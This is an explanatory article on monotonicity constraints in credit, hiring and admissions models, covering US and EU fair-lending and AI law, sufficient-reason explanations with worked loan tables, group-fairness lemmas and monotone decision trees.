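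Regulation B now says that the Act doesn't provide for the effects test. Lenders still can't treat people differently on a prohibited basis, or use a neutral-looking input as a proxy to intentionally advantage or disadvantage a protected group. The age rule remains in place. The main change for a lender choosing between two models is that this regulation no longer gives it a reason to compare their unintended effects on different groups. The change doesn't affect whether monotonicity improves or worsens those effects, which is a mathematical question.

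Other laws may still give it such a reason. *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, warns that lenders may still be liable for unintended effects under state fair-lending laws and the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. But Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, like the CFPB, has stopped bringing claims over unintended effects.

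The new rule may not survive in its present form. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged it in a federal court in Washington. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October, according to a press release from NCLC, which represents them alongside the Legal Defense Fund (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

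### Europe

Annex III of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including assessing people's creditworthiness (except to detect fraud), filtering job applications and evaluating candidates, and deciding on admission to schools and universities. Providers of such systems must manage risks, check their data, keep documentation, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act doesn't require monotonicity constraints, but a developer could present one as a way to manage risk.

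Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk AI system significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The lender, employer or university must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied its high-risk requirements to lending, hiring and admissions from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2, 2027 at the latest, so the binding date in the current consolidated text may differ from the one in the 2024 version.

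EU data-protection law gives people a right to information about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), a mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result, and that handing over a complex formula would not be enough.

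The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their personal data would have led to a different result. Monotonicity restricts the explanations a company could have to give. Without it, an accurate explanation might be that the customer would have got the contract with a lower income. The judgment doesn't forbid that explanation, but few companies would want to give it.

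### Supervisors of US banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, that asked banks to examine whether their models were conceptually sound. One recommended check was to make small changes to a model's inputs and see whether the outputs stayed within an expected range. A search for monotonicity violations fits that description well, but the guidance left each bank to decide what to expect. The agencies can revise such guidance without new legislation, and it doesn't give a refused borrower a right to a monotone score.

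A constraint also doesn't address supervisors' concerns about which inputs a bank uses. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A score that rises with every month of rent paid on time can still raise that concern, because it uses rent records.

### Hiring and admissions

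US employment law has its own one-sided rule on age. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 and over, and in *General Dynamics Land Systems v. Cline* (2004) the Supreme Court held that the Act doesn't stop an employer from favoring an older worker over a younger one.

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act doesn't guarantee that experience will count in a candidate's favor. In *Kleber v. CareFusion* (2019), a 58-year-old lawyer had applied for a job advertised for people with no more than seven years of experience. A federal appeals court held that outside applicants can't use the Act to challenge a hiring practice merely because it has a worse effect on older people. They can still sue over intentional age discrimination.

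In 2000 a federal appeals court allowed a police department to turn away applicants who scored too high on an intelligence test. The department, in New London, Connecticut, interviewed only applicants who scored between 20 and 27, on the theory that cleverer recruits would get bored and leave. Robert Jordan scored 33 and sued. The court ruled against him, finding that the city had a rational basis for its policy.

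In admissions, a Texas law comes closer to requiring monotonicity. It requires public universities to admit eligible applicants who finished in the top tenth of their high-school class, although the University of Texas at Austin may cap the share of places it fills this way. Where the guarantee applies in full, a student in the top tenth can't lose a place by ranking higher. For applicants below that line, universities may weigh grades, test scores, family circumstances and other factors, and the law doesn't explicitly bar them from counting a better grade against an applicant.

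## What can a refused applicant be told when the classifier is monotone?

A lender with a monotone classifier can promise on the application form that a higher income, with everything else unchanged, will never lower an applicant's score.

Explaining a particular refusal takes more work. US lenders have to give specific reasons, but a score usually depends on all the inputs at once, so it isn't obvious which ones to name. One rigorous answer is a sufficient reason, a set of the applicant's inputs that guarantees refusal whatever the values of the others. If *v* is the applicant's record and *κ* is the classifier's decision, a set *S* of inputs is sufficient when

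*κ*(*x*) = refuse for every *x* that has *x*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ for all *i* in *S*.

The whole record always meets this condition, so the useful reasons are the minimal ones, where leaving out any input would break the guarantee.

### Testing a reason with one model call

Checking the definition directly would mean trying every combination of the other inputs, and ten inputs with ten values each have ten billion combinations. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the classifier is monotone, checking one combination is enough. The test is to keep the inputs in *S* as they are, set all the others to their most favorable values, and run the classifier on this imaginary applicant. If it still refuses, *S* is sufficient, because nobody who shares those inputs can have more favorable values for the others. If it approves, the imaginary applicant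 is a counterexample.

To find a minimal reason, the lender starts from the applicant's own record and goes through the inputs one at a time:

1. Set the next input to its most favorable value.
2. If the classifier still refuses, drop that input from the reason and leave it at the favorable value.
3. If the classifier approves, keep the input in the reason and restore the applicant's own value.

One pass through the inputs is enough, because an input that had to stay fixed when few others were free would also have to stay fixed when more were free.

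For a refusal by a classifier with two outcomes, this takes one call per input. The general version, which also handles several ordered grades, takes two calls per input because it checks that the best and worst values of the free inputs lead to the same grade. Either way, the number of calls grows linearly with the number of inputs. The lender needs to know that the classifier is monotone and be able to run it, but doesn't need to know how it works inside. For yes-or-no inputs, *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) traces the speed result to Goldsmith and colleagues (2005).

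### A worked refusal

Suppose a lender approves applicants who score at least 80 points under this rule:

- one point for each $1,000 of income, up to 80 points
- one point for each year in the current job, up to 10 points
- one point for each $1,000 of savings, up to 20 points
- minus ten points for each missed payment in the past two years, counting at most two.

An applicant earns $40,000, has been in the same job for five years, has $5,000 in savings and has missed two payments. The table shows every model call, with the most favorable values in bold.

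| Call | Income | Years in job | Savings | Missed payments | Score | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own record | $40,000 | 5 | $5,000 | 2 | 30 | Refuse | |
| 1 | **$80,000** | 5 | $5,000 | 2 | 70 | Refuse | Drop income |
| 2 | **$80,000** | **10** | $5,000 | 2 | 75 | Refuse | Drop years in job |
| 3 | **$80,000** | **10** | **$20,000** | 2 | 90 | Approve | Keep savings |
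| 4 | **$80,000** | **10** | $5,000 | **0** | 95 | Approve | Keep missed payments |

The applicant's savings and missed payments are therefore a sufficient reason. The method uses only the decisions, so it would work the same way if the scores came from a monotone neural network.

Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, show how to widen the exact values in a reason into ranges. Here, someone with two missed payments but the best possible income and job record scores 70 plus their savings points, so the lender would refuse them at any savings below $10,000. It could tell the applicant:

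"We refused your application because you missed two payments in the past two years and have less than $10,000 in savings. We would refuse anyone in that position, whatever their income and however long they had been in their job."

The statement is true, but it doesn't show how far short the applicant fell. With $10,000 in savings and nothing else changed, the score would be 35, still far below 80.

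### What would have reversed the decision

To find changes that would have led to approval, Marques-Silva and colleagues run the procedure in reverse. The lender starts with every input at its most favorable value and puts the applicant's own values back one at a time. If the classifier still approves after a value is put back, that input can stay as it is; otherwise it has to change.

| Call | Income | Years in job | Savings | Missed payments | Score | Decision | Consequence |
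|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best record | **$80,000** | **10** | **$20,000** | **0** | 110 | Approve | |
| 1 | $40,000 | **10** | **$20,000** | **0** | 70 | Refuse | Income must change |
| 2 | **$80,000** | 5 | **$20,000** | **0** | 105 | Approve | Years in job can stay |
| 3 | **$80,000** | 5 | $5,000 | **0** | 90 | Approve | Savings can stay |
| 4 | **$80,000** | 5 | $5,000 | 2 | 70 | Refuse | Missed payments must change |

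An income of $80,000 and no missed payments would together have reversed the refusal. The lender can then try lower incomes, still with no missed payments, and find that $70,000 is just enough. Monotonicity makes this search quick because if one income is enough, every higher income is too.

Any change that reverses a refusal must alter at least one input in every sufficient reason for it, because any sufficient reason left intact would still guarantee refusal. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) develops this connection between reasons and reversing changes for classifiers in general.

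### Several true reasons

If the lender tests the same applicant's inputs in the opposite order, it gets a different reason. The score is 50 with no missed payments, rises to 65 when savings are also set to their best value, and reaches 70 when the job record is too. The applicant would be refused at all three scores, so the lender drops those inputs from the reason, leaving only income. It could truthfully say that it refuses everyone who earns less than $50,000.

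Both reasons are minimal, although one has two inputs and the other has one. The lender chooses the order, so it can influence which reason the applicant hears. The mathematics doesn't determine which is the "principal" reason that US law requires.

Giving applicants all the reasons isn't always practical. *On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) gives the example of an election in which a candidate wins all 21 votes. Any 11 of those votes are a sufficient reason for the victory, so there are 352,716 minimal reasons. Even counting the reasons can be hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues prove that, for a monotone classifier with *N* inputs, deciding whether a decision has more than *N*/2 minimal reasons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The same holds for counting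 the minimal changes that would reverse a decision.

Finding the reason with the fewest inputs is NP-complete even for monotone neural networks, as El Harzli, Cuenca Grau and Horrocks (2022) prove in *Cardinality-Minimal Explanations for Monotonic Neural Networks*.

An applicant may care about one input, such as their age. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) shows that it is easy to check whether an input belongs to every reason for a refusal. The lender sets that input alone to its most favorable value, and if the decision changes, every reason includes it. Checking whether an input belongs to at least one reason is much harder (NP-hard), even for monotone classifiers.

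### How the method performs

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared their program with Anchor, a popular tool that searches for simple rules that usually lead to the same prediction. They used two small data sets, one on bankruptcy risk and one on diabetes.

| | Bankruptcy risk | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases explained | 39 | 69 |
| Average model calls, Anchor | 1,217 | 2,967 |
| Average model calls, monotone method | 24 | 16 |
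| Average inputs in a reason, Anchor | 2.18 | 1.26 |
| Average inputs in a reason, monotone method | 2.0 | 1.27 |
| Cases where Anchor's reason had a counterexample | 64.1% | 18.8% |

Anchor is designed to find rules that hold most of the time, so a counterexample doesn't necessarily mean the method has failed. But a lender couldn't use such a rule to tell an applicant that it would have refused them "whatever their income".

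They also listed every minimal reason and every minimal reversing change for each case they tested in two data sets. They found an average of 2.35 per case for a neural network predicting cars' fuel consumption and 9.09 for the diabetes model. Running the classifiers took more than 99% of the computing time, so listing the explanations added a negligible amount. The theoretical difficulty of listing them all therefore need not matter for small models.

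The reasons were much less useful in a test on loans. El Harzli and colleagues trained a monotone network on 28 inputs from LendingClub, an online loan marketplace. The sufficient reasons they found contained 27.6 inputs on average, almost the whole application, while the changes that would reverse a decision involved only 1.8. The two results are connected because every sufficient reason must include each input that could reverse the decision if moved alone to its limit. For a model like this, a lender would do better to tell applicants what would have changed the decision.

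The length of a reason also depends on which value counts as the most favorable. If a model accepts incomes up to ten million dollars, setting income to that limit may reverse almost any refusal, so nearly every reason will include income. A lower limit can give shorter reasons, but the guarantee then covers only incomes up to that limit.

### Without full monotonicity

The one-call test can give a false guarantee if the classifier isn't monotone. Suppose the lender's model gave 30 extra points to people earning between $55,000 and $60,000. The test would still set income to $80,000 and the model would refuse the loan, so the test would indicate that the applicant's savings and missed payments were sufficient for refusal. But someone with the same savings and missed payments, an income of $60,000 and ten years in the job would score 85 and get the loan.

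Cooper and Marques-Silva show that explaining a refusal is closely tied to finding the highest score an applicant could reach with some inputs fixed. If that score is below the cut-off, the fixed inputs are enough to guarantee the refusal. A monotone score is highest when every other input takes its most favourable value, but in other models the maximum could occur at any combination of values. For one class of scores with diminishing returns, explanations are easy to find for approvals but hard to find for refusals.

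Izza and colleagues used a logic solver to explain random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, without requiring monotonicity. For German credit data with 21 inputs, they found a minimal reason in 0.36 seconds on average. Their solver needs the full structure of the forest and has no general guarantee of speed. Still, for models of moderate size, *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) seems too strong in calling monotonicity the most important assumption behind computing explanations of this kind.

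Most lending models are only partly monotone, and Marques-Silva and colleagues left that case for future research. A lender can still use their method by fixing all the unconstrained inputs at the applicant's values, because the model is then fully monotone in the rest. The reason then reads "given the purpose of your loan and the region you live in, your savings and missed payments were enough for us to refuse you." This reason is valid but may include unconstrained inputs that don't matter. The lender can check for these by testing every combination of the unconstrained inputs' values, if there are few. With five loan purposes and ten regions, each check takes at most 50 calls to the model. But checking every combination would rarely be practical in Cole and Williamson's German credit model, which has 51 unconstrained inputs.

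Decisions based on free text are even harder to explain. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler et al., 2026) points out that a record with a fixed list of inputs always has a sufficient reason, even if that reason is the whole record. When the explanation has to be a passage of text, there may be none. The word "great" signals a good review but also appears in "not great", so it can't guarantee a positive label even when it is the entire review. Similarly, an employer that uses a language model to read résumés may be unable to point to any passage that guarantees rejection.

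### From explanation to advice

Applicants tend to infer more from a lender's advice than the lender has promised. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whose bank refuses her a loan and suggests raising her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She assumes that saving more than the target would also work and that the advice will still hold when she is 34.

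If raising the balance to a target would get an applicant approved, a monotonicity constraint on the balance ensures that exceeding the target would too, provided nothing else changes. Without the constraint, exceeding the target can lead to a refusal. Günther and colleagues show a random forest in which someone who works more hours than advised loses the approval. *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) tries to avoid this without constraining the model, by searching for advice that still works if the applicant exceeds the target.

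Her second assumption is safe only if the score can't fall with age. The advice can fail if another constrained input gets worse or an unconstrained input changes, but not if other constrained inputs improve. Günther and colleagues therefore propose that lenders state the conditions. In their example, based on German credit data, the model refuses an applicant who has no savings. The lender advises saving 100 marks or more, but warns that the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

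Changing one feature can also change another. Suppose the applicant in the worked example waits until the missed payments no longer count, then takes a new job that pays the recommended $70,000. Time in the current job drops to zero, so the score is 75 and the lender refuses again. This doesn't violate monotonicity, because one merit improved while another got worse. The lender could have warned that someone who changes jobs would need to earn $75,000.

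Links between inputs affect sufficient reasons too. Nobody can have worked for more years than they have lived, but the one-call test may create such an applicant when it sets inputs to their best values. If the classifier refuses this impossible applicant, the reason is still valid. If it approves, the lender may keep an input in the reason that isn't needed to guarantee refusal for real applicants. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, find that ignoring such links can greatly increase the number of superfluous reasons.

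A lender may also update its model while an applicant is still following advice based on the old one, a problem that *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) addresses. If the new model is monotone too, the applicant's improvements won't count against them, but they may no longer be enough for approval.

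## Does a monotone classifier treat groups fairly?

A monotone classifier does not necessarily treat groups fairly. Monotonicity compares one person with another, while the usual measures of group fairness compare group averages, so a classifier can pass either test and fail the other. *Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) treats monotonicity and parity between groups as separate facets of fairness.

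### Three measures of group fairness

Statistical parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from every group. The idea behind it, that decisions should be statistically independent of group membership, is the most widely adopted standard of group fairness according to a review by Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*. For a model that gives scores, Wang and Gupta write the condition as

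E[*f*(*X*, *Z*) | *Z* = *j*] = E[*f*(*X*, *Z*) | *Z* = *k*] for every pair of groups *j* and *k*,

where *Z* is the group, *X* is everything else the model knows, and E is the average.

Sometimes the groups have an order, such as levels of poverty, and the aim is to favor one end. One-sided statistical parity then requires only that the average score never fall as poverty increases, so a gap in favor of the poorer group is acceptable.

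Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates only among people who merit a favorable decision, such as applicants who would repay a loan. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group would repay and 40 of 100 in another. A lender approves 45 of the 60, 30 of the 40 and nobody else. It approves 75% of the applicants who would repay in each group, which satisfies equal opportunity. But it approves 45% of all applicants in one group and 30% in the other, which violates statistical parity.

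### Favoring poorer applicants but scoring them lower

Wang and Gupta's theoretical results concern a constraint on the group variable itself. For example, a college might never score an applicant from a poorer school below an otherwise identical applicant from a richer school. This constraint doesn't guarantee one-sided parity because of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every category can reverse when the categories are combined. In this invented example, the college knows only the type of school and whether the applicant's test results are strong or weak.

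| | Richer schools | Poorer schools |
|---|---|---|
| Score with strong results | 70 | 75 |
| Score with weak results | 30 | 35 |
| Share of applicants with strong results | 80% | 20% |
| Average score | 62 | 43 |

Applicants from poorer schools get five extra points regardless of their results, but their average score is 19 points lower because far fewer of them have strong results.

Wang and Gupta's Lemma 1 limits how large this gap can be. Let *C* be the largest value, over all *x*, of the share of richer applicants with inputs *x* divided by the share of poorer applicants with the same inputs. (For continuous inputs, densities replace shares.) If the scores are never negative and the model is monotone in poverty, then

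average score of richer applicants ≤ *C* × average score of poorer applicants.

The proof first replaces each richer applicant's score with the score that an otherwise identical poorer applicant would get. Monotonicity means that no score falls, and in the example the average rises from 62 to 67. The proof then bounds this new average. No combination of inputs is more than *C* times as common among richer applicants as among poorer ones, so the new average is at most *C* times the poorer applicants' average. In the example, *C* is 80/20 = 4, so the limit is 4 × 43 = 172.

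A limit of 172 on an average of 62 is too loose to be useful. The lemma gives a much tighter limit when the groups are alike. If 55% of richer and 50% of poorer applicants had strong results, *C* would be 1.1, and the richer applicants' average could be at most 10% higher than the poorer applicants'. But *C* tends to grow with the number of inputs. With ten independent inputs, each with a largest ratio of 1.5, it is about 58. The lemma also covers a model that ignores the group, since such a model is trivially monotone in the group.

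For yes-or-no decisions, Lemma 3 gives a tighter limit. If the scores in the table are percentage chances of admission, richer applicants are admitted at 1.44 times the rate of poorer applicants, and Lemma 3 limits this ratio to 1.54. Lemma 4 gives a corresponding limit for equal opportunity. However, both limits depend on the mix of people admitted from each group, and a college that knows that mix can usually calculate its admission rates directly.

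### Correcting a model that breaks the rule

Projection makes an existing model monotone by replacing it with the monotone model whose scores differ least from the original ones in total squared distance. Lemma 2 shows that this can't increase the average parity violation, which is the sum of the gaps between neighboring groups divided by the number of groups.

The lemma is weaker than it sounds. When the gaps are added up, every group in the middle cancels out, leaving only the difference between the richest and poorest groups. Projection can only lower or keep the richest group's score at each *x*, and only raise or keep the poorest group's, so that difference can't grow. A middle group can still pull further ahead of the poorest, as in this example with three types of school:

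| | Richest | Middle | Poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with strong results | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Original score, strong results | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Projected score, strong results | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Score with weak results, before and after | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Original average | 65 | 64 | 48 |
| Projected average | 60 | 72 | 48 |

The gap between the richest and poorest groups falls from 17 points to 12, but the gap between the middle and poorest groups rises from 16 to 24. With only two groups this can't happen. The lemma also doesn't cover constraints on merits such as income, or a model trained from scratch with constraints, which may differ from the projection.

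Wang and Gupta trained constrained models on 619,327 school projects from the donation website. Their unconstrained model with two inputs, poverty level and number of students reached, ranked schools at the second-highest poverty level below slightly richer ones, whatever the number of students. They then constrained the model to favor poorer schools and projects that reached more students. The table shows the largest gap against a poorer group among the four poverty levels, in percentage points.

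| Inputs | Constraints | Statistical parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Both inputs | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 28 | None | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 28 | The same two inputs | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Test AUC barely changed. The constraints helped less with 28 inputs, which Wang and Gupta attribute to weaker limits of the kind in Lemmas 3 and 4. All the gaps were under one percentage point before the constraints were added, so the experiment doesn't show how monotonicity would affect a large gap.

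### Equal averages can hide violations

Statistical parity doesn't guarantee that individuals are treated fairly either. Wang and Gupta describe a hypothetical sports team that chooses among men and women whose heights have the same distribution. The team accepts every man above the median height and every woman below it. Half of each sex gets in, so statistical parity holds, but at any height the team accepts everyone of one sex and nobody of the other.

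A developer who pursues parity between groups can make a classifier violate monotonicity. Cole and Williamson give a synthetic example in which a higher score should count in a person's favor. They measure group balance by the odds ratio, the odds of a favorable outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other, so 1 means parity. A penalty for group imbalance reduced the ratio from 2.58 to 1.13, but people with scores between 0.9 and 4.0 then fared worse than someone with a score of exactly 0.9. Adding a monotonicity constraint removed this violation without worsening group balance, with an odds ratio of 1.11.

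The dip arises because a model that can't see group membership can still act on where each group is common. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan:

| Credit record | Group A | Group B | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 10 | 50 | 20% |
| Fair | 50 | 30 | 55% |
| Good | 40 | 20 | 90% |

A decision is correct if the lender approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who wouldn't. The next table gives the most accurate rule under each set of conditions.

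| Conditions | Who gets a loan | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fair and good records | 90% | 50% | 73% |
| Parity, same rule for both groups | Good records and half of the poor ones | 45% | 45% | 60% |
| Parity and monotonicity, same rule for both groups | Everyone | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| Parity, separate rules | A: good records and a fifth of the fair ones; B: fair and good records | 50% | 50% | 71% |

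In the second row, the lender refuses everyone with a fair record because most of them belong to group A. It approves some people with poor records because most of them belong to group B, so anyone with a fair record would have had a better chance of approval with a poor one.

The third row shows that monotonicity and exact parity can be very hard to combine. If the lender approves shares *a*, *b* and *c* of people with poor, fair and good records, group A's approval rate exceeds group B's by

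20(*b* − *a*) + 20(*c* − *a*) percentage points.

Under a monotone rule neither term can be negative, so the gap is zero only if *a*, *b* and *c* are equal and the credit record makes no difference. The same is true of any single merit on which one group is ahead at every level. With several inputs, a lender can narrow the gap by giving more weight to merits on which the groups are similar.

An odds ratio of 1.11 therefore doesn't show that a monotone model is any good, since a lottery would score 1. Cole and Williamson also tested monotone neural networks on real data about law students, German credit applicants and the criminal defendants in the COMPAS data set, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. They describe the monotone networks as having similar or slightly lower accuracy, but plot accuracy against group balance without listing the values. Avoiding both kinds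 of resentment seems to have reduced accuracy little on these data sets, but the results are reported too coarsely to say by how much.

### Reordering that monotonicity doesn't prevent

Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove a general version of the conflict. If the best prediction a model can make without knowing anyone's group violates parity, then no group-blind score that satisfies parity can rank everyone within each group in the same strict order as that prediction does. The proof assumes that the other inputs never reveal a person's group with certainty.

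This theorem is about the order of predicted outcomes, not merits, and the people who change places may not form a comparable pair. So the theorem doesn't rule out a monotone classifier with parity, but a monotonicity constraint may not protect those people. Divol and Gaucher show that the most accurate group-blind score with parity relies on an estimate of each person's group, so people can lose out for resembling the wrong group.

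*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) illustrates this with simulated hiring data. Past hiring depended only on work experience, and men averaged 11 years and women five. A method that equalized hiring rates without using gender as an input learned to favor long hair, and it rejected several women with short hair and more than 12 years of experience. Such a rule can be monotone in experience, because more years still help an applicant when hair length is held fixed.

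An employer can leave out hair length, but other clues to gender are harder to remove. Lipton and colleagues also used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program. To simulate past discrimination, they changed a quarter of the women's admissions to rejections. Under the same method, 43 people in the test data who would otherwise have been admitted were rejected. Five of them were women whose other characteristics, such as country and interests, resembled those of male applicants.

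Separate cut-offs for each group avoid this. Lipton and colleagues prove that such cut-offs are the most accurate way to achieve parity, and they keep people within each group in order of predicted outcome. In the loan example, they give 71% correct decisions, close to the 73% possible without parity. But most people in group A with a fair record would be refused a loan they would have got as members of group B. US lenders also generally can't use race or sex in this way.

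Even separate rules can disadvantage strong candidates under other definitions of parity, such as predictive parity, which requires that the same share of approved people succeed in each group. In simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the most profitable way to achieve this was sometimes to reject the best candidates in the smaller group. This lowered the success rate among that group's approved candidates to match the larger group's, so the decision maker could approve more people from the larger group.

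A score can also be accurate on average and still rank qualified members of a particular group too low. In *On the Within-Group Fairness of Screening Classifiers*, Okati, Tsirtsis and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) adjust scores so that, within each group, people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. In tests on US Census data, this often required only slightly coarser scores and slightly longer shortlists.

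### Unequal access to merits

A critic can object that monotonicity protects people who already have advantages. Students at well-funded schools get better preparation for tests, and a rule that consistently rewards higher scores passes that advantage on. Cole and Williamson themselves discuss the unequal schooling behind test scores. Benítez-Peña and colleagues similarly note that treating similar people similarly can perpetuate inequality if the inputs reflect it. Tan (2026) notes in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* that a monotone credit score can still put some groups at a disadvantage. One refusal can also lead to more, since someone who can't get a loan has fewer chances to build a record of repaying one.

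One reply is that ignoring a merit may hurt the people this is meant to help. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, consider a college that stops reading admissions essays to simplify its ranking of applicants. Disadvantaged students who write excellent essays then get no credit for them. If strong essays are rarer among disadvantaged students, the college also gains a reason to count disadvantage against applicants, because it now helps predict the quality of the unread essay. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for any simplified rule of this kind, some more complex rule selects better applicants and admits more disadvantaged ones at some admission rates, and does no worse on either count at the rest.

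Forcing parity without considering what causes a gap can also hurt the people it is meant to help. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) discusses a group-blind parity method that favors applicants to fields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants to male-dominated fields, such as machine learning. This would put a woman applying to study machine learning at a disadvantage and give other women less reason to apply.

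A better remedy may be to account for the disadvantage in the model. In this section's first example, the college could raise the bonus for poorer schools from 5 points to 24. Both groups would then average 62, and the score would still be monotone in test results and in poverty. A lender has less freedom to give a bonus for low income, because it already counts high income as a merit.

The strength of the first reply depends on whether the merit means the same thing for everyone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that two applicants with identical records are equally qualified, regardless of group. But if one student reached a test score with years of tutoring and another reached the same score with none, the second may well be the stronger candidate. A college that uses a rule rewarding higher scores can't tell them apart unless it also collects information about their schooling.

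## How are decision trees and boosted trees made monotone?

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a person, such as whether their income is above $40,000, and each result determines the next test. The tests divide all possible people into groups, called leaves, and everyone in the same leaf gets the same prediction.

A developer can check exactly whether a single tree is monotone and repair it if necessary. Gradient boosting, which is common in credit scoring, adds up many trees, so the developer has to apply the constraint while growing each tree.

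### Testing a single tree

If a higher value is better on every input, each leaf has a lowest corner, the worst-placed person who could fall into it, and a highest corner, the best-placed one. Feelders gives an exact test based on these corners. A tree is non-monotone if and only if it has two leaves *s* and *t* with

class(*s*) > class(*t*) and min(*s*) ≤ max(*t*),

where min(*s*) is the lowest corner of *s*, max(*t*) is the highest corner of *t*, and ≤ has to hold on every input. In other words, the lowest corner of a leaf with a higher class does not exceed the highest corner of a leaf with a lower class on any input.

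If max(*t*) is at least as good as min(*s*) on every input, the tree violates monotonicity, because the person at max(*t*) gets the lower class. Conversely, if anyone in *t* is at least as good on every input as someone in *s*, then max(*t*) is at least as good as min(*s*), so comparing these two corners detects any violation between the two leaves. A tree with *k* leaves therefore needs at most *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons, however many different people it could classify.

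Potharst and Feelders draw a small tree with three yes-or-no inputs. With invented labels for a loan decision, it looks like this:

- Does the applicant have a high income?
  - No. Do they have savings?
    - No: refuse (leaf A)
    - Yes: approve (leaf B)
  - Yes. Have they been in their job for a long time?
    - No: refuse (leaf C)
    - Yes: approve (leaf D)

The corners below list income, time in the job and savings in that order, with 1 for the better value.

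| Leaf | Lowest corner | Highest corner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 000 | 010 | Refuse |
| B | 001 | 011 | Approve |
| C | 100 | 101 | Refuse |
| D | 110 | 111 | Approve |

The test compares each approving leaf with each refusing leaf. B's lowest corner is higher than A's highest corner on savings, and D's lowest corner is higher than A's highest on income and C's highest on time in the job, so those three pairs pass. B and C fail because B's lowest corner, 001, is no higher than C's highest corner, 101, on any input. An applicant with savings, a low income and a short time in the job gets the loan, but would lose it if their income rose.

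With continuous inputs, the comparison must be strict where two leaves' boxes only touch at a cut-off, because no one belongs to both. If some inputs are unconstrained, the two leaves must also overlap on those inputs, because two people are comparable only if they have the same values for them.

### Repairing or replacing the tree

Arie Ben-David proposed in 1995 to discourage violations while the tree grows. A standard algorithm chooses the split that leaves the classes least mixed, as measured by a quantity *E*. Ben-David's method minimizes *E* + *RA* instead, where *R* is a weight that the developer chooses and *A* measures disorder:

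*A* = −1 / log₂(*I*), with *I* = *W* / (*k*² − *k*).

*W* is the number of leaf pairs that break the rule, counting each pair twice, and *A* is zero when no pair breaks it. The loan tree has one such pair among four leaves, so *I* is 2/12 and *A* is about 0.39. If half of all pairs broke the rule, *A* would be 1.

This is a soft constraint, because a split that separates the classes well enough can outweigh the penalty. The penalty weights all pairs of leaves equally, even those that hardly anyone falls into. Feelders suggests weighting each pair by the product of the two leaves' shares of the data instead. A violation may also disappear after further splits, so penalizing it early can steer the algorithm away from a tree that would have ended up monotone.

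Potharst and Feelders describe a method that guarantees a monotone tree. Whenever the algorithm creates a box, it adds the box's lowest and highest corners to the training data as invented cases. It gives the lowest corner the highest class that the existing cases allow, and the highest corner the lowest. If both corners have the same class, monotonicity requires everyone between them to have it too, so the box becomes a leaf.

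The same idea can repair a finished tree. In the loan example's training data, 000 and 100 were refused, and 001 and 110 were approved. Because 001 was approved, the corner 101 of leaf C must be approved too, so the algorithm splits leaf C by savings. This gives a monotone tree with five leaves. A new tree grown from the same data has only three leaves and approves anyone with savings or a long time in their job. Both trees are monotone and fit all four cases, but they disagree about an applicant whose only merit is a long time in the job.

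This guarantee requires training data with no violations of monotonicity in the recorded outcomes, which Feelders considers very unlikely for past loans. The requirement fails if even one borrower lost their job and defaulted while a worse-placed borrower repaid.

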